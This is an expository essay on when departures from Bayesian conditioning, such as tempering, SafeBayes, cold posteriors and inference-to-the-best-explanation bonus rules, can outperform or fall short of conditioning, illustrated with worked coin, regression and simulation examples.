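One example in Frick, Iijima and Ishii's 2021 working paper is about someone learning how able she is. Suppose able people succeed at 80% of tasks and others at 20%, and she starts with a credence of 0.5 in being able. In an experiment the paper cites, people raised the likelihood ratio to the power 0.27 after good news about their ability and 0.17 after bad news. After one success, a Bayesian would have a credence of 0.80 in being able, someone who updates like the people in the experiment would have 0.59, and someone who uses a power of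 0.1 for both kinds of news would have 0.53. Using 0.1 for both also gives a less accurate credence after a failure than the experiment's powers do, so with a single piece of evidence it is the worse bias in every decision problem.

With many pieces of evidence, the ranking reverses. After 20 tasks, someone with equal powers still agrees with a Bayesian about which hypothesis is more probable, because she underreacts to successes and failures equally. Someone with powers of 0.27 for successes and 0.17 for failures will think herself able after only 8 successes. If she is not able, she makes this mistake 3.2% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a Bayesian. Frick and colleagues prove that, with enough evidence, even a tiny bias that weights some evidence more than other evidence is worse than a large bias that weights all evidence equally.

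### Prices that undermine their own justification

Berk's theorem assumes that the agent's choices do not affect the data. But a firm that learns about demand from its sales sees only what happens at the prices it sets. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) develops a general framework for agents who act and learn within a false model. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what can happen under a popular method called Thompson sampling. In each period, a firm using this method draws a hypothesis at random according to its current credences and acts as if that hypothesis were true.

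Suppose hypothesis A predicts a weekly profit of 8 at a high price and 3 at a low one, and hypothesis B predicts 4 and 9. The actual profit at each price varies randomly around a fixed average. The result depends on which hypothesis is closer to that average at each price.

| True average profit (high price, low price) | Closer at the high price | Closer at the low price | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
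| 7, 4 | A | A | Settles on A and the high price |
| 7, 8 | A | B | Settles on A or B, depending on chance |
| 5, 5.5 | B | A | Never settles |

In the middle row, an unlucky run of early data can leave the firm charging the high price for good, which costs it 1 a week. In the last row, the best price under each hypothesis is the one at which the other hypothesis fits better. The firm therefore keeps switching prices, and its total loss grows in proportion to time. Its beliefs never settle, even though it conditions correctly on every observation.

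### The reply that she should use a larger model

A Bayesian will say that the agent with the coin should have considered more than two hypotheses. If she had spread her prior over every chance of heads between 1/4 and 3/4, which covers all the mixtures, conditioning would have led her to 2/3. Bervoets and colleagues agree that an agent using the slow rule learns the same thing in the long run as a Bayesian with this larger model. They also note that counting heads would work here, although counting doesn't help when each kind of observation occurs only once.

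The larger model also does well in the short run. The table shows approximately how much more log loss, in nats, each agent has over the first 1,000 tosses than someone who knows the true chance. Every agent starts with an even prior.

| Agent | True chance 2/3 | True chance 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on two hypotheses | 18 | 0.7 |
| Moves 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the way | 8 | 18 |
| Always moves a tenth of the way | 5 | 4 |
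| Conditions on every chance from 1/4 to 3/4 | 2 | 3 |

The shrinking fractions do surprisingly badly because they shrink so fast. With a true chance of 2/3, the agent typically predicts only about 0.63 after 1,000 tosses and needs about 100,000 tosses to reach 0.65. Fractions that shrink more slowly, such as 1/√n, also satisfy a version of the theorem and learn much faster. The larger model still beats both slow rules in the table, whichever chance is true.

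The reply succeeds for the coin. She doesn't have to know in advance that she will need the larger model. If she gives half of her prior to it and half to the original two hypotheses, her total log loss will exceed that of the better one by at most 0.7 nats. She can also check whether the original hypotheses fit the data. If the chance of heads were 3/4, 667 heads in 1,000 tosses would be about six standard deviations too few. Bervoets and colleagues suggest using the slow rule as a test, since a credence that doesn't approach 0 or 1 is a sign that all the hypotheses are false.

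The larger model is harder to find when the agent doesn't know what is missing. Bervoets and colleagues imagine someone who thinks that diet and sleep affect health independently, when in fact diet also affects sleep. Under each of her hypotheses, good diets and good sleep are uncorrelated. But they are correlated in a mixture of "good diets and good sleep are both common" and "both are rare", so the slow rule can learn the correlation without her having thought of it. The slow rule also takes little computation. With 1,000 hypotheses, she stores 1,000 credences, while a Bayesian who considers all their mixtures needs a prior over every possible set of 1,000 weights.

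A defender of conditioning could reply that the slow updater is a Bayesian with different hypotheses. At each toss, the averaging rule gives the same credences as conditioning on hypotheses pulled towards the agent's current prediction. If she predicts 2/3 and moves a tenth of the way, she updates as if her hypotheses were 0.675 and 0.625 instead of 3/4 and 1/4. But these substitute hypotheses change with every toss, and the only practical way to work them out is to follow the slow rule. Massari calls finding them directly "a nearly impossible cognitive task".

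Vassend (2021), in *On the Ecological and Internal Rationality of Bayesian Conditionalization*, goes further and argues that other rules can be more rational than conditioning even for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The coin example supports this only weakly, because such an agent could easily consider all the mixtures. Vassend also argues for a broader notion of rationality in which maximising expected utility matters less, but a defender of conditioning need not accept that notion.

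An agent who suspects that her model is wrong can be cautious without adding hypotheses to it. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes an agent who hedges more when her hypotheses explain past data badly and less when one of them explains it well. Her behaviour can cycle as her caution rises and falls with the evidence.

Adding hypotheses can slow down learning about what matters. Frick and colleagues prove that someone who considers the true model alongside a false one can do worse than someone who is certain of a slightly false model. In the ability example, suppose she also considers it possible that the tasks are easy, so that able people succeed at 95% of them and others at 40%. If she is able, then after 20 tasks she has a 3.2% chance of wrongly thinking she probably isn't, because a less able person could also succeed 12 times if the tasks were easy. Someone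 who is certain of the slightly wrong figures of 85% and 25% has only a 1% chance of making this mistake.

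## Fitting a curve with the wrong noise model, where data should count for less or more

An agent whose hypotheses are all false may still have a good one among them, but conditioning does not always lead the agent to it. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) ran an experiment in which one hypothesis had exactly the right curve and substantial prior probability. As data came in, the Bayesian posterior moved away from that hypothesis. They got much better results by tempering, which raised the likelihood to a power below 1 so that each data point counted for less.

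### Points that are too easy

In the simplest version, a statistician wants to learn how y depends on x. For each data point, a computer tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the computer picks x at random between −1 and 1 and sets y to random noise that averages zero. If it lands tails, the computer sets both x and y to exactly zero. The right curve is therefore the flat line y = 0.

The statistician considers polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50. Her prior favours simple ones and puts about 56% of its probability on horizontal lines. Her only mistake is to assume that the noise has the same variance at every x, when in fact there is no noise at x = 0. The flat line is still the best of her hypotheses by both squared error and KL divergence.

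After 100 points, the Bayesian's average curve swung well away from zero. About half of those points were at zero, exactly on the right curve, and they ruined the estimate. When Grünwald and van Ommen dropped them and kept the other 50 or so, the same Bayesian method did very well.

Their main experiment replaces the powers of x with 50 separate variables, only four of which affect y. According to a longer 2014 report with the same title, the Bayesian's squared error, averaged over the data up to about the hundredth point, was around three times the best achievable. She also expected smaller errors than she made. With 100 candidate variables, she needed far more data to recover. When the noise really was equal everywhere, the extra variables did no harm.

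This happens because a Bayesian predicts by averaging over hypotheses. The curves she gives substantial weight to all pass close to zero at x = 0 but disagree elsewhere, so her averaged prediction is narrow at zero and wide everywhere else, much like the true distribution and unlike any of her single hypotheses. This gives her an excellent log loss. In one run she was more than 30 nats ahead of the best single hypothesis after about 90 points, although under her own prior such a lead had a probability of less than one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, and they say that anyone who cares only about log loss should keep using ordinary Bayes. But the curves she averages to get this score are bad, and so is their average.

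### A worked example of tempering

Tempering replaces the usual posterior with

new credence in θ ∝ (likelihood of θ)^η × old credence in θ

where θ is a hypothesis and η is the power. At η = 1 this is conditioning, and at η = 0 the agent never learns anything.

Suppose the data are 20 scattered points with a noise variance of 1 and 20 points at zero. One hypothesis is a flat line at zero with a noise variance of 0.5 everywhere. The other is a wiggly curve with a noise variance of 0.25. The curve also passes through the 20 points at zero, but it follows some of the noise in the scattered points, so its squared errors add up to 10, compared with 20 for the flat line. The statistician's prior odds are 10,000 to 1 for the flat line, because the wiggly curve is only one of a great many.

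A normal density with variance σ² is proportional to exp(−error²/2σ²)/σ. The exponents add up to −20 for both hypotheses, so they cancel. The remaining 1/σ favours the wiggly curve by a factor of √2 for every point, including those at zero.

| Data and power | Factor favouring the wiggly curve | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered points only, η = 1 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 10 to 1 for the flat line |
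| All 40 points, η = 1 | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 105 to 1 for the wiggly curve |
| All 40 points, η = 0.4 | 2⁸ = 256 | 39 to 1 for the flat line |

The points at zero don't help distinguish the two curves, because both pass through them. They are evidence only that the noise is small. Because the model assumes equal noise everywhere, this makes the wiggles look real. Raising the likelihood to the power 0.5 would exactly undo the effect of these points here.

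### How SafeBayes picks the power

The right power depends on how the model is wrong, which the statistician doesn't know. Grünwald and van Ommen use a method called SafeBayes, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, to choose it from the data:

1. List some candidate powers. In the main experiment there were 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each power, go through the data in order. Before each point, work out the tempered posterior from the earlier points.
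3. Score that posterior on the new point by taking the log loss of each hypothesis separately and then averaging these losses, weighted by the credences.
4. Add up the scores and choose the power with the lowest total.

Step 3 must compute each hypothesis's log loss before averaging, so that a posterior scores well only if the individual hypotheses in it predict well. A Bayesian would average the predictions first and then take the log loss, but that score favors hypercompression and tends to pick a power close to 1. A second version of the method scores the single hypothesis with the average parameters, and neither version was clearly better.

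In the experiments with the wrong noise model, SafeBayes typically set the power to about 0.4, and its errors were far smaller than those of ordinary Bayes. When the model was right, SafeBayes usually did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. It did better in one such experiment because the true effects were much smaller than expected under the prior.

With a fixed set of variables, tempering with power η gives the same average curve as ordinary conditioning from a tighter prior, with its variance multiplied by η. Choosing the power therefore amounts to choosing how tight the prior is. Grünwald and van Ommen tried making that choice by standard Bayesian methods, and the results were terrible, because these methods again use the log loss of averaged predictions as the criterion.

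The obvious remedy is to drop the assumption of equal noise, and Grünwald and van Ommen accept that anyone who looked at a plot of these data would probably do so. They are concerned about real data in which the fault is harder to see. They cite preliminary work by Rianne de Heide, who found that ordinary Bayes overfitted daily maximum temperatures in Seattle and air pollution measurements in London, and that SafeBayes did substantially better. In the supplement to their paper, they say that SafeBayes cannot handle other kinds of misspecification either.

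### Why the power did not matter for the coin

Bervoets and colleagues show that with finitely many hypotheses, tempering leads to the same long-run beliefs as conditioning. This is consistent with the regression experiment, where the damage happens before the limit is reached.

Tempering shrinks a hypothesis's lead in log likelihood but doesn't change its prior odds. A hypothesis that starts at 10,000 to 1 against needs a lead of 9.2 nats to reach even odds under conditioning, and 23 nats under tempering with a power of 0.4. When there are only a few hypotheses, a lucky lead soon disappears, and the power affects only how quickly the agent becomes certain. When there are very many, some bad hypothesis is likely to have a large lucky lead at any given time, and its low prior odds keep its posterior probability down.

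Such luck also lasts longer when the model is false. Grünwald and van Ommen illustrate this with a coin and two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.2 or 0.8. If the chance is really 0.8, the 0.2 hypothesis will fit 50 tosses as well as the 0.8 hypothesis in fewer than one case in 10,000. If it is really 0.6, both hypotheses are false and 0.8 is the better one, but 0.2 will fit as well about 10% of the time.

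With 50 or 100 variables, the Bayesian in the regression experiment eventually recovered. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that she never would with infinitely many, but an experiment can't establish that. Grünwald and John Langford had proved a result of this kind in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem.

The two papers also have different goals for the posterior. Bervoets and colleagues want the mixture of hypotheses that predicts best, while SafeBayes is designed to find the best single hypothesis. On their coin, SafeBayes would score the mixture that predicts perfectly at 0.715 nats per toss (lower is better) and would favor putting all the weight on 3/4, which scores 0.654. SafeBayes would therefore be the wrong tool for the coin, unlike for the curve, where the problem was a good mixture of bad hypotheses.

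### Neural networks that did better with over-weighted data

In 2020 the opposite adjustment, giving the data more weight, seemed to help with Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian neural network assigns probabilities to the possible settings of its weights and predicts by averaging over them. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) raised the whole posterior to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature. T = 1 is ordinary Bayes. At T = 0.1, each training example counts ten times and, unlike in regression tempering, the prior is also raised to the tenth power.

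They tested one network that classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and another that judged whether film reviews were favourable. In both cases the Bayesian average at T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained in the usual way, and lowering T improved it. For the photographs, temperatures below 1/10 gave clearly better accuracy and log loss, and even T = 0.0001 was better than T = 1. For the reviews, the best range was roughly 0.01 to 0.2, equivalent to counting each review between 5 and 100 times.

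The result, known as the cold posterior effect, was awkward for researchers who had spent years trying to approximate the Bayesian posterior more closely. Wenzel and colleagues found that many earlier papers had used low temperatures without drawing attention to it, in one case because of a programming mistake, and then looked for the cause of the effect.

Poor approximation seemed unlikely to be the cause, because on small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, the method performed best at T = 1, as it should in theory. The prior seemed a more likely cause. It gave every weight an independent normal distribution, and a typical network drawn from it put nearly all the photographs into the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

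Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argued that the usual models overestimate the noise in the labels. Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 have high-quality labels, so a second label on the same photograph would add little information, and a colder posterior reflects this better. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) gives a related explanation based on how people curate such datasets. If a photograph enters the dataset only when five people independently give it the same label, and a hypothesis gives that label a probability of p, then the probability of all five agreeing on it is p⁵. Using p as the likelihood counts only one of the five labels, and raising it to the power of 5 counts them all.

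In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) attribute much of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on flipped and cropped copies of each image. The copies carry some extra information, but the likelihood counts each image only once. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared.

Augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues didn't use it there. Izmailov and colleagues repeated that test with a narrower prior and a sampling method that needed far more computation. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures they tried, and it beat conventional training. Since they changed both the sampling and the prior, the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the earlier result. On photographs that had been blurred or otherwise corrupted,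 however, their sampled networks did worse than conventional ones, and cooling helped considerably.

Recent work has found new cases where cooling helps, for different reasons. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that networks learning simple video games by trial and error played clearly better at lower temperatures. It also cites a proof that tempering makes no difference to predictions under several conditions, including a large sample, which such networks lack at first. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) examines an approximation that saves computation by treating the weights as independent. In the cases it studies, the approximation can make predictions too uncertain, and a suitable low temperature makes them match those of the exact Bayesian posterior. Cooling there corrects the approximation's error, so its success is not evidence against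 Bayes' rule. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) continues the study of such approximations in linear networks.

So the evidence from neural networks no longer supports a general rule that data should count for more than they do in Bayesian updating. In the clearest cases, the likelihood had left out information that the data contained. The regression model had the opposite error, because it treated points that contained no information about the curve as evidence about it.

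### A departure from Bayes or a repair

Sometimes tempering is ordinary conditioning with a better likelihood. If a clerk has entered every observation twice, raising the likelihood to the power of one-half corrects the mistake exactly. In a regression with a known noise variance, a power of 0.4 has the same effect as multiplying that variance by 2.5. The correspondence is less exact in classification, because probabilities raised to a power no longer add up to 1. For example, squaring 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.81 and 0.01. Adlam and colleagues accept that changing the temperature then doesn't exactly match changing the prior.

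Grünwald and van Ommen offer a more general reinterpretation. Write f\* for the true distribution, f(θ) for the one that hypothesis θ predicts, and f(best) for that of the best hypothesis. Now replace each f(θ) with

f\* × (f(θ) / f(best))^η

The new version of the best hypothesis is the true distribution, so the new model is correct. If η is small enough, none of the new distributions adds up to more than 1, and we can assign any missing probability to an imaginary outcome that never happens. Conditioning in this model gives exactly the tempered posterior, because f\* and f(best) are the same for every θ and cancel. This explains why tempering works, but the statistician could not have started from this model, since writing it down requires knowing the true distribution.

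Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, justify such updates without assuming that any hypothesis is true. The agent wants to know which θ has the lowest average loss in the long run, where the loss can be any measure suited to her purpose. She chooses new credences that minimise

w × (average loss on the data) + (KL divergence from her prior)

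with each hypothesis's loss weighted by the new credences. The first term draws her towards hypotheses that fit, and the second holds her near what she believed before. The solution is

new credence in θ ∝ exp(−w × loss of θ) × old credence in θ

This is Bayes' rule with log loss and w = 1, and tempering with log loss and any other w. Because losses add up, updating on two batches of data in turn gives the same answer as updating on both at once. Bissiri and Walker (2009) report in *On Bayesian learning from Bernoulli observations* that only KL divergence has this property within a broad family of divergences.

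In the worked example, the statistician cares about the curve, so she could use squared error as her loss. The points at zero then have no effect, since both curves fit them perfectly. The wiggly curve's squared error is lower by 10 units. With w = 0.5, which matches the true noise at the scattered points, this multiplies the wiggly curve's odds by e⁵, or about 148, and the flat line remains ahead by 67 to 1. With w = 1, the factor is about 22,000, and the wiggly curve is ahead by 2 to 1. The framework gives the form of the update but not how much the data should count. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018), a later paper on the same approach, stresses that w must be calibrated against the prior for the resulting credences to be meaningful as probabilities.

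A fixed weight, chosen in advance for a reason, is therefore best seen as a repair. SafeBayes departs further from Bayes because it chooses the power again as data arrive, so today's posterior is not simply tomorrow's prior. It also uses a score that a Bayesian who trusted her model would have no reason to prefer. Judged by that model, the theorems about the horse-racing tip still apply and conditioning is best. Grünwald and van Ommen answer that the statistician only partly believes her model. She trusts it to contain a good curve but not to describe the noise correctly, and a single posterior used for every purpose can't express that difference.

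## A race to find a coin's bias, where the best explanation gets extra credit

Tempering changes how much the data count for every hypothesis. Another departure from Bayes' rule gives extra credit only to the hypothesis that best explains the data so far. This is a numerical version of inference to the best explanation, the everyday habit of believing whatever would best explain what we see. For example, someone who finds her new car missing in the morning concludes that a thief took it, because she can think of no better explanation.

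A Bayesian can agree with her by giving theft a higher prior or likelihood than the alternatives. In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen sketched a rule that goes beyond this, so that he could criticise it. Igor Douven has since defended the rule, mainly with computer simulations in which it finds the truth faster than conditioning does.

### How the bonus works

Most of the simulations use a coin whose chance of heads is 0, 0.1, 0.2 or so on up to 1. Two agents start with a credence of 1/11 in each of these eleven hypotheses and update after every toss. One conditions. The other calculates

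old credence in H × likelihood of H + bonus for H

for each hypothesis H, and divides the results by their total to get her new credences. The bonus is a fixed number c for the hypothesis closest to the frequency of heads so far, and zero for the rest. If two are equally close, they share it. With c = 0, this is conditioning.

Suppose the bonus c is 0.1 and the first toss lands heads. For "always heads", credence times likelihood is 1/11 × 1 = 0.091, and the total over all eleven hypotheses is 0.5. The Bayesian's credence in "always heads" becomes 0.091/0.5 = 0.18. The other agent adds the bonus and gets (0.091 + 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.32. If the second toss lands tails, the bonus goes to the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The other agent's credence in it rises to 0.39, compared with 0.15 for the Bayesian.

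The bonus is fixed, but the likelihoods shrink as the evidence is described in more detail, so the result depends on the description the agent uses. Suppose ten tosses include five heads. A Bayesian ends with a credence of 0.27 that the coin is fair, however she describes the tosses. With a bonus of 0.1, an agent who updates once on the number of heads reaches 0.67, and one who updates once on the exact sequence reaches 0.998.

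Taken literally, the rule can also give a high probability to a hypothesis that the data have refuted. After 20 heads and then a tail, the frequency of heads is 0.952, which is closer to 1 than to 0.9. The bonus therefore goes to "always heads", and an agent who has updated after each toss remains 99% confident in it.

### Faster to the truth, and to falsehoods

Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, simulated 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each chance of heads, with a bonus of 0.05. He recorded when each agent's credence in the truth first passed 0.9. The bonus agent most often got there at around the hundredth toss, whatever the coin, and the Bayesian usually took considerably longer. For a coin that always lands heads, he reports 14 tosses for the bonus agent and 23 for the Bayesian. (The formulas give 12 and 22, so the gap is about the same.)

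The bonus often goes to a false hypothesis. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin produce exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, so after the tenth toss the bonus goes to a wrong hypothesis about three times in four. The bonus agent had a higher average Brier penalty for most of the coins. Douven notes that none of these differences was statistically significant, which only reflects the number of simulations he ran. If the coins are equally likely, as they are under the prior, the accuracy theorem guarantees that the Bayesian has the lower expected penalty.

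In a 2013 paper, which Pettigrew discusses in the blog post *Accuracy and explanation* (2020), Douven raised the threshold to 0.99. The bonus agent tended to pass it sooner than the Bayesian, whether the hypothesis was true or false. He then turned this into a game in which tossing stopped once one agent's credence in a hypothesis passed 0.99. That agent gained points if the hypothesis was true and lost points if it was false. The bonus agent scored better on average.

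### Doctors under selection

Douven's 2020 paper sets the race in an intensive care unit. A patient's condition has eleven possible values, all equally likely, and a doctor receives one positive or negative test result per unit of time. The patient's risk of death rises over time. The doctor must treat as soon as her credence in some value passes 0.9, and may not treat before then. The right treatment lowers the risk, and a wrong one raises it.

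Each simulation began with 200 doctors. A quarter used Bayesian conditioning and a quarter used the bonus rule. The rest used one of two rules based on measures of explanatory power by I. J. Good and Karl Popper, which give a hypothesis extra credit in proportion to how much better than expected it predicted the result. Each non-Bayesian doctor had a bonus chosen at random between 0 and 0.25. After every doctor had treated 100 patients, the half whose patients had the best survival rates stayed on, and copies of them replaced the other half.

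After 100 generations, no Bayesians were left in any of the 100 simulations. Most of the remaining doctors used the bonus rule, with a bonus of about 0.01. On average, 87.3% of their patients survived. By Douven's count, they saved 14 more lives per 10,000 patients than doctors using Popper's rule and 24 more than those using Good's. But the bonus had to be small. In the first generation, when the average bonus was 0.125, doctors using this rule did much worse than the Bayesians.

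The other two rules are close to tempering. Good's rule multiplies the Bayesian result by 1 + c × log(likelihood/expected likelihood), which for small c is about the same as raising the likelihood to the power 1 + c. The surviving doctors who used it had an average c of 0.117, so they counted each test about 1.12 times. The average for Popper's rule was 0.227, but his measure is about half as large, which gives a power of about 1.11. Both groups had therefore evolved to over-react slightly, by nearly the same amount.

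With only two hypotheses and even prior odds, a doctor who gives each test result 1.12 times the weight a Bayesian would reaches a credence of 0.9 when the Bayesian is at 0.88. Her over-reaction has the same effect as updating by Bayes' rule and treating slightly sooner, an option the simulation did not allow.

### Pettigrew's reply

Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, argues that Douven's results give no reason to abandon conditioning. He first objects to Douven's measure of speed, which is the toss at which an agent is most likely to first become confident of the truth. Consider a rule that ignores everything until the tenth toss, then becomes certain of whichever hypothesis matches the number of heads so far and never changes again. If this rule is ever right, it is right from the tenth toss, so it beats both agents by this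 measure. So would a rule that instead always picks the next hypothesis up from the one that matches.

The points games have a different fault. Suppose a player may name a hypothesis after each toss, gaining a point if she is right and losing one if she is wrong. A Bayesian who maximises expected points will name a hypothesis whenever her credence in it is above 0.5. If the rules make her wait for 0.9, she can't use that strategy, so we learn little about her credences from a poor score.

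Pettigrew's argument for conditioning extends Brown's theorem from one decision to a lifetime of decisions. As long as the agent also learns from her evidence at each time which decision she faces, she expects conditioning to serve her at least as well as any other rule. The same holds for accuracy, however she weights different times. Someone who cares only about her credences at the end of the week should plan to condition, and so should a scientist whose credences determine which experiment she runs next.

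Douven objects that expected accuracy isn't all that matters. In his 2013 simulations, the bonus agent beat the Bayesian on accuracy more often than she lost at every checkpoint between 100 and 1,000 tosses. But her leads were usually small, and her deficits were large. Pettigrew compares this to a drug that nobody should take, because it brings a small or very small benefit two times in three but otherwise causes complications far worse than the disease.

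He and R. A. Briggs also have an argument that doesn't rely on expected values. For any prior combined with a rule other than conditioning, there is a prior that, combined with conditioning, has greater total accuracy in every possible case. *Accuracy and explanation* treats this as the stronger objection to the bonus rule. But that prior may differ from the original one, so the argument doesn't show that conditioning from equal credences beats the bonus rule for every coin. In Douven's simulations, it fails to do so for some coins.

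Pettigrew agrees with Douven that being open to a sure loss does not by itself make an agent irrational. But he rejects Douven's suggestion that the agent avoid the loss by adopting a new prior from which conditioning would give the same posteriors as the bonus rule. Suppose an urn holds three balls, either two violet and one green or the reverse, with equal probability. If the agent draws a violet ball, a bonus of 0.1 raises her credence in "two violet" to 0.72, whereas conditioning on her original prior would raise it to 0.67. To reach 0.72 by conditioning while treating the colours alike, she would need a prior that gives a 0.72 chance of drawing violet from an urn she knows is two-thirds violet. Switching to that prior without new evidence would also expose her to a sure loss.

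### Letting the Bayesian choose when to stop

The doctors' prior matched the patients they treated, so the Bayesians did not lose because of a bad prior. They lost because of the threshold. In one of Douven's illustrations, the right treatment halves a patient's risk of death, p, and a wrong one changes it to (1 + p)/2. A doctor with credence q in her diagnosis expects treatment to leave a risk of

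q × p/2 + (1 − q) × (1 + p)/2 = (1 + p − q)/2

Treating the patient gives her a lower chance of dying than p, her chance if untreated, whenever q is above 1 − p. If she already has an even chance of dying, treatment is better once q passes 0.5. In the simulation, however, a doctor with a credence of 0.85 doesn't treat her, even when time has run out.

Douven cites research that found that thresholds predict how physicians decide, and suggests that treatment could become worthwhile at 0.9, perhaps because of long-term side effects. But the doctors are scored only on survival, and the best threshold for survival changes as the risk rises.

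A smaller race shows how much the threshold matters. A coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, with equal probability. An agent pays for each toss, stops when she likes, and earns $100 if she correctly says which kind of coin it is. A Bayesian's credence in the likelier kind depends only on the size of the lead between heads and tails. It is 0.84 with a lead of two, 0.93 with three and 0.97 with four, so with a threshold of 0.9 she stops at a lead of three. An agent with a bonus of 0.25 and the same threshold always stops at a lead of two. The table shows their average earnings after paying for the tosses.

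| Agent | Tosses cost $4 | Tosses cost $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions, stops above 0.9 | $67 | $86 |
| Adds a bonus of 0.25, stops above 0.9 | $71 | $81 |
| Conditions, stops at the best moment | $71 | $87 |

A threshold of 0.9 is too high when each toss carries a large penalty, and the bonus makes up for it. When the penalty is small, the threshold is slightly too low and the bonus makes matters worse. A Bayesian who chooses when to stop does at least as well as the bonus agent in both cases, stopping at a lead of two when the penalty is large and four when it is small.

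This is true in general if the coin's bias is drawn from the agent's prior. The bonus agent's plan for when to stop and what to answer depends only on the tosses. The Bayesian sees the same tosses, so she could follow the same plan, and will if she has no better one. Because her prior is correct, the plan she expects to do best also does best on average. Working out that plan can be hard, and a busy doctor may only manage a crude threshold, but lowering the threshold is no harder than adding a bonus.

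### Agents who share their opinions

In 2017 Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers simulated groups whose members each toss a coin with the same unknown bias. In each round, the members update on their own tosses, then average their credences with those of others who roughly agree with them. Except when the chance of heads was 0.1 or 0.9, some combination of a bonus for the best explanation and a range for averaging ended with a lower average Brier penalty than conditioning did with any range.

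Pettigrew replies that the Bayesians in these groups follow Bayes' rule when they update on their own evidence, but not when they average their credences with other members'. Averaging is a reasonable way to summarise a group's opinion, but a member who knows how the others update should treat their credences as evidence about what they saw. With the violet and green balls, suppose two people each draw a violet ball, put it back, and reach a credence of 2/3 in "two violet". Averaging leaves them both at 2/3, whereas a Bayesian would infer that the other person had also drawn a violet ball and move to 4/5. Averaging discards some of the evidence, and a rule that over-reacts to the rest may partly make up for that.

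She doesn't have to reconstruct every draw. Since they began with equal credences and drew independently, each can multiply their two credences in each hypothesis and rescale the results so that they sum to 1, which turns 2/3 and 1/3 into 4/5 and 1/5. Pettigrew cites a more general shortcut from Jean Baccelli and Rush Stewart that uses geometric instead of ordinary averages.

### Tossing the coin in dim light

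The bonus rule's largest win came when the agents couldn't see the coin clearly. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations*, Trpin and Pellert compared Jeffrey's rule with a version that adds a bonus of 0.1. In half light, for example, both agents are 0.75 confident of how each toss landed. The table covers 55,000 simulations of up to 1,500 tosses, using all eleven coins and several levels of light. The Brier penalty here adds up the errors for all eleven hypotheses, so it can reach 2.

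| | Jeffrey's rule | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| First passes 0.95 for the true hypothesis | 16% | 49% |
| First passes 0.95 for a false hypothesis | 24% | 30% |
| Never passes 0.95 | 60% | 20% |
| Average Brier penalty after 100 tosses | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average Brier penalty after 1,000 tosses | 1.06 | 0.02 |

The agent using Jeffrey's rule eventually stops learning. Suppose the coin always lands heads and the light makes him 0.8 confident that each toss landed heads. After about 15 tosses, he expects heads with probability 0.8 before he looks. Seeing another toss then doesn't change his confidence in heads, so his credence in "always heads" stays at only about 0.3.

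But he is using Jeffrey's rule badly. Someone who already expects heads and then dimly sees the coin land heads should be more than 0.8 confident that it did, because the glimpse adds to what she already knew. A Bayesian could instead condition on how each toss looked. If she thinks appearances are right 80% of the time, her credence in "always heads" passes 0.9 after 30 tosses.

The simulation also helps the bonus agent because dim light makes the agents less sure of a toss, but the outcome they consider likelier is always the one that occurred. She awards the bonus by counting likelier outcomes, so she has a perfect record of the tosses. A Bayesian who allowed for mistakes that never happen would misjudge some coins, for example by mistaking a chance of 0.7 for 0.8, but that error would come from her model of the light.

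Trpin and Pellert also tried a bag of 100 coins, half of them fair and most of the rest nearly fair, and gave the agents matching priors. The bonus agent was less accurate early on, with a penalty of 0.54 after 100 tosses compared with 0.48 for the other agent. In 47% of simulations, the first hypothesis she held with more than 0.95 confidence was false, compared with 3% for the other agent. With more tosses, she became more accurate than him. They conclude that the bonus rule suits cases with abundant evidence but is a poor choice when evidence is limited.

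### Tuning a rule to its setting

In *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence*, Dellsén and Trpin study agents who can be wrong about how a toss landed. An agent who is 90% confident of the result is wrong 10% of the time. They study rules for deciding what to believe outright, without credences. One rule is to pick the best explanation of all the evidence, and another is to ignore any evidence that is too uncertain. Under a third, more cautious rule, the agent finds the best explanation with and without each uncertain item, and believes only what all those explanations have in common. If some explanations point to a fair coin and others to a two-headed one, she concludes only that the coin is one or the other.

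The tests covered 780 combinations of settings, varying the number of tosses and hypotheses, the cutoff for calling evidence certain, and the rewards for true and false beliefs. A true belief earned a larger reward if it ruled out more of the false hypotheses. The cautious rule did best when there were many hypotheses and mistakes were penalized heavily. The bolder rules often beat it when there were only three hypotheses or mistakes carried no penalty. No Bayesian rule was tested, so these results compare ways of inferring the best explanation with one another and don't show whether any of them beats conditioning.

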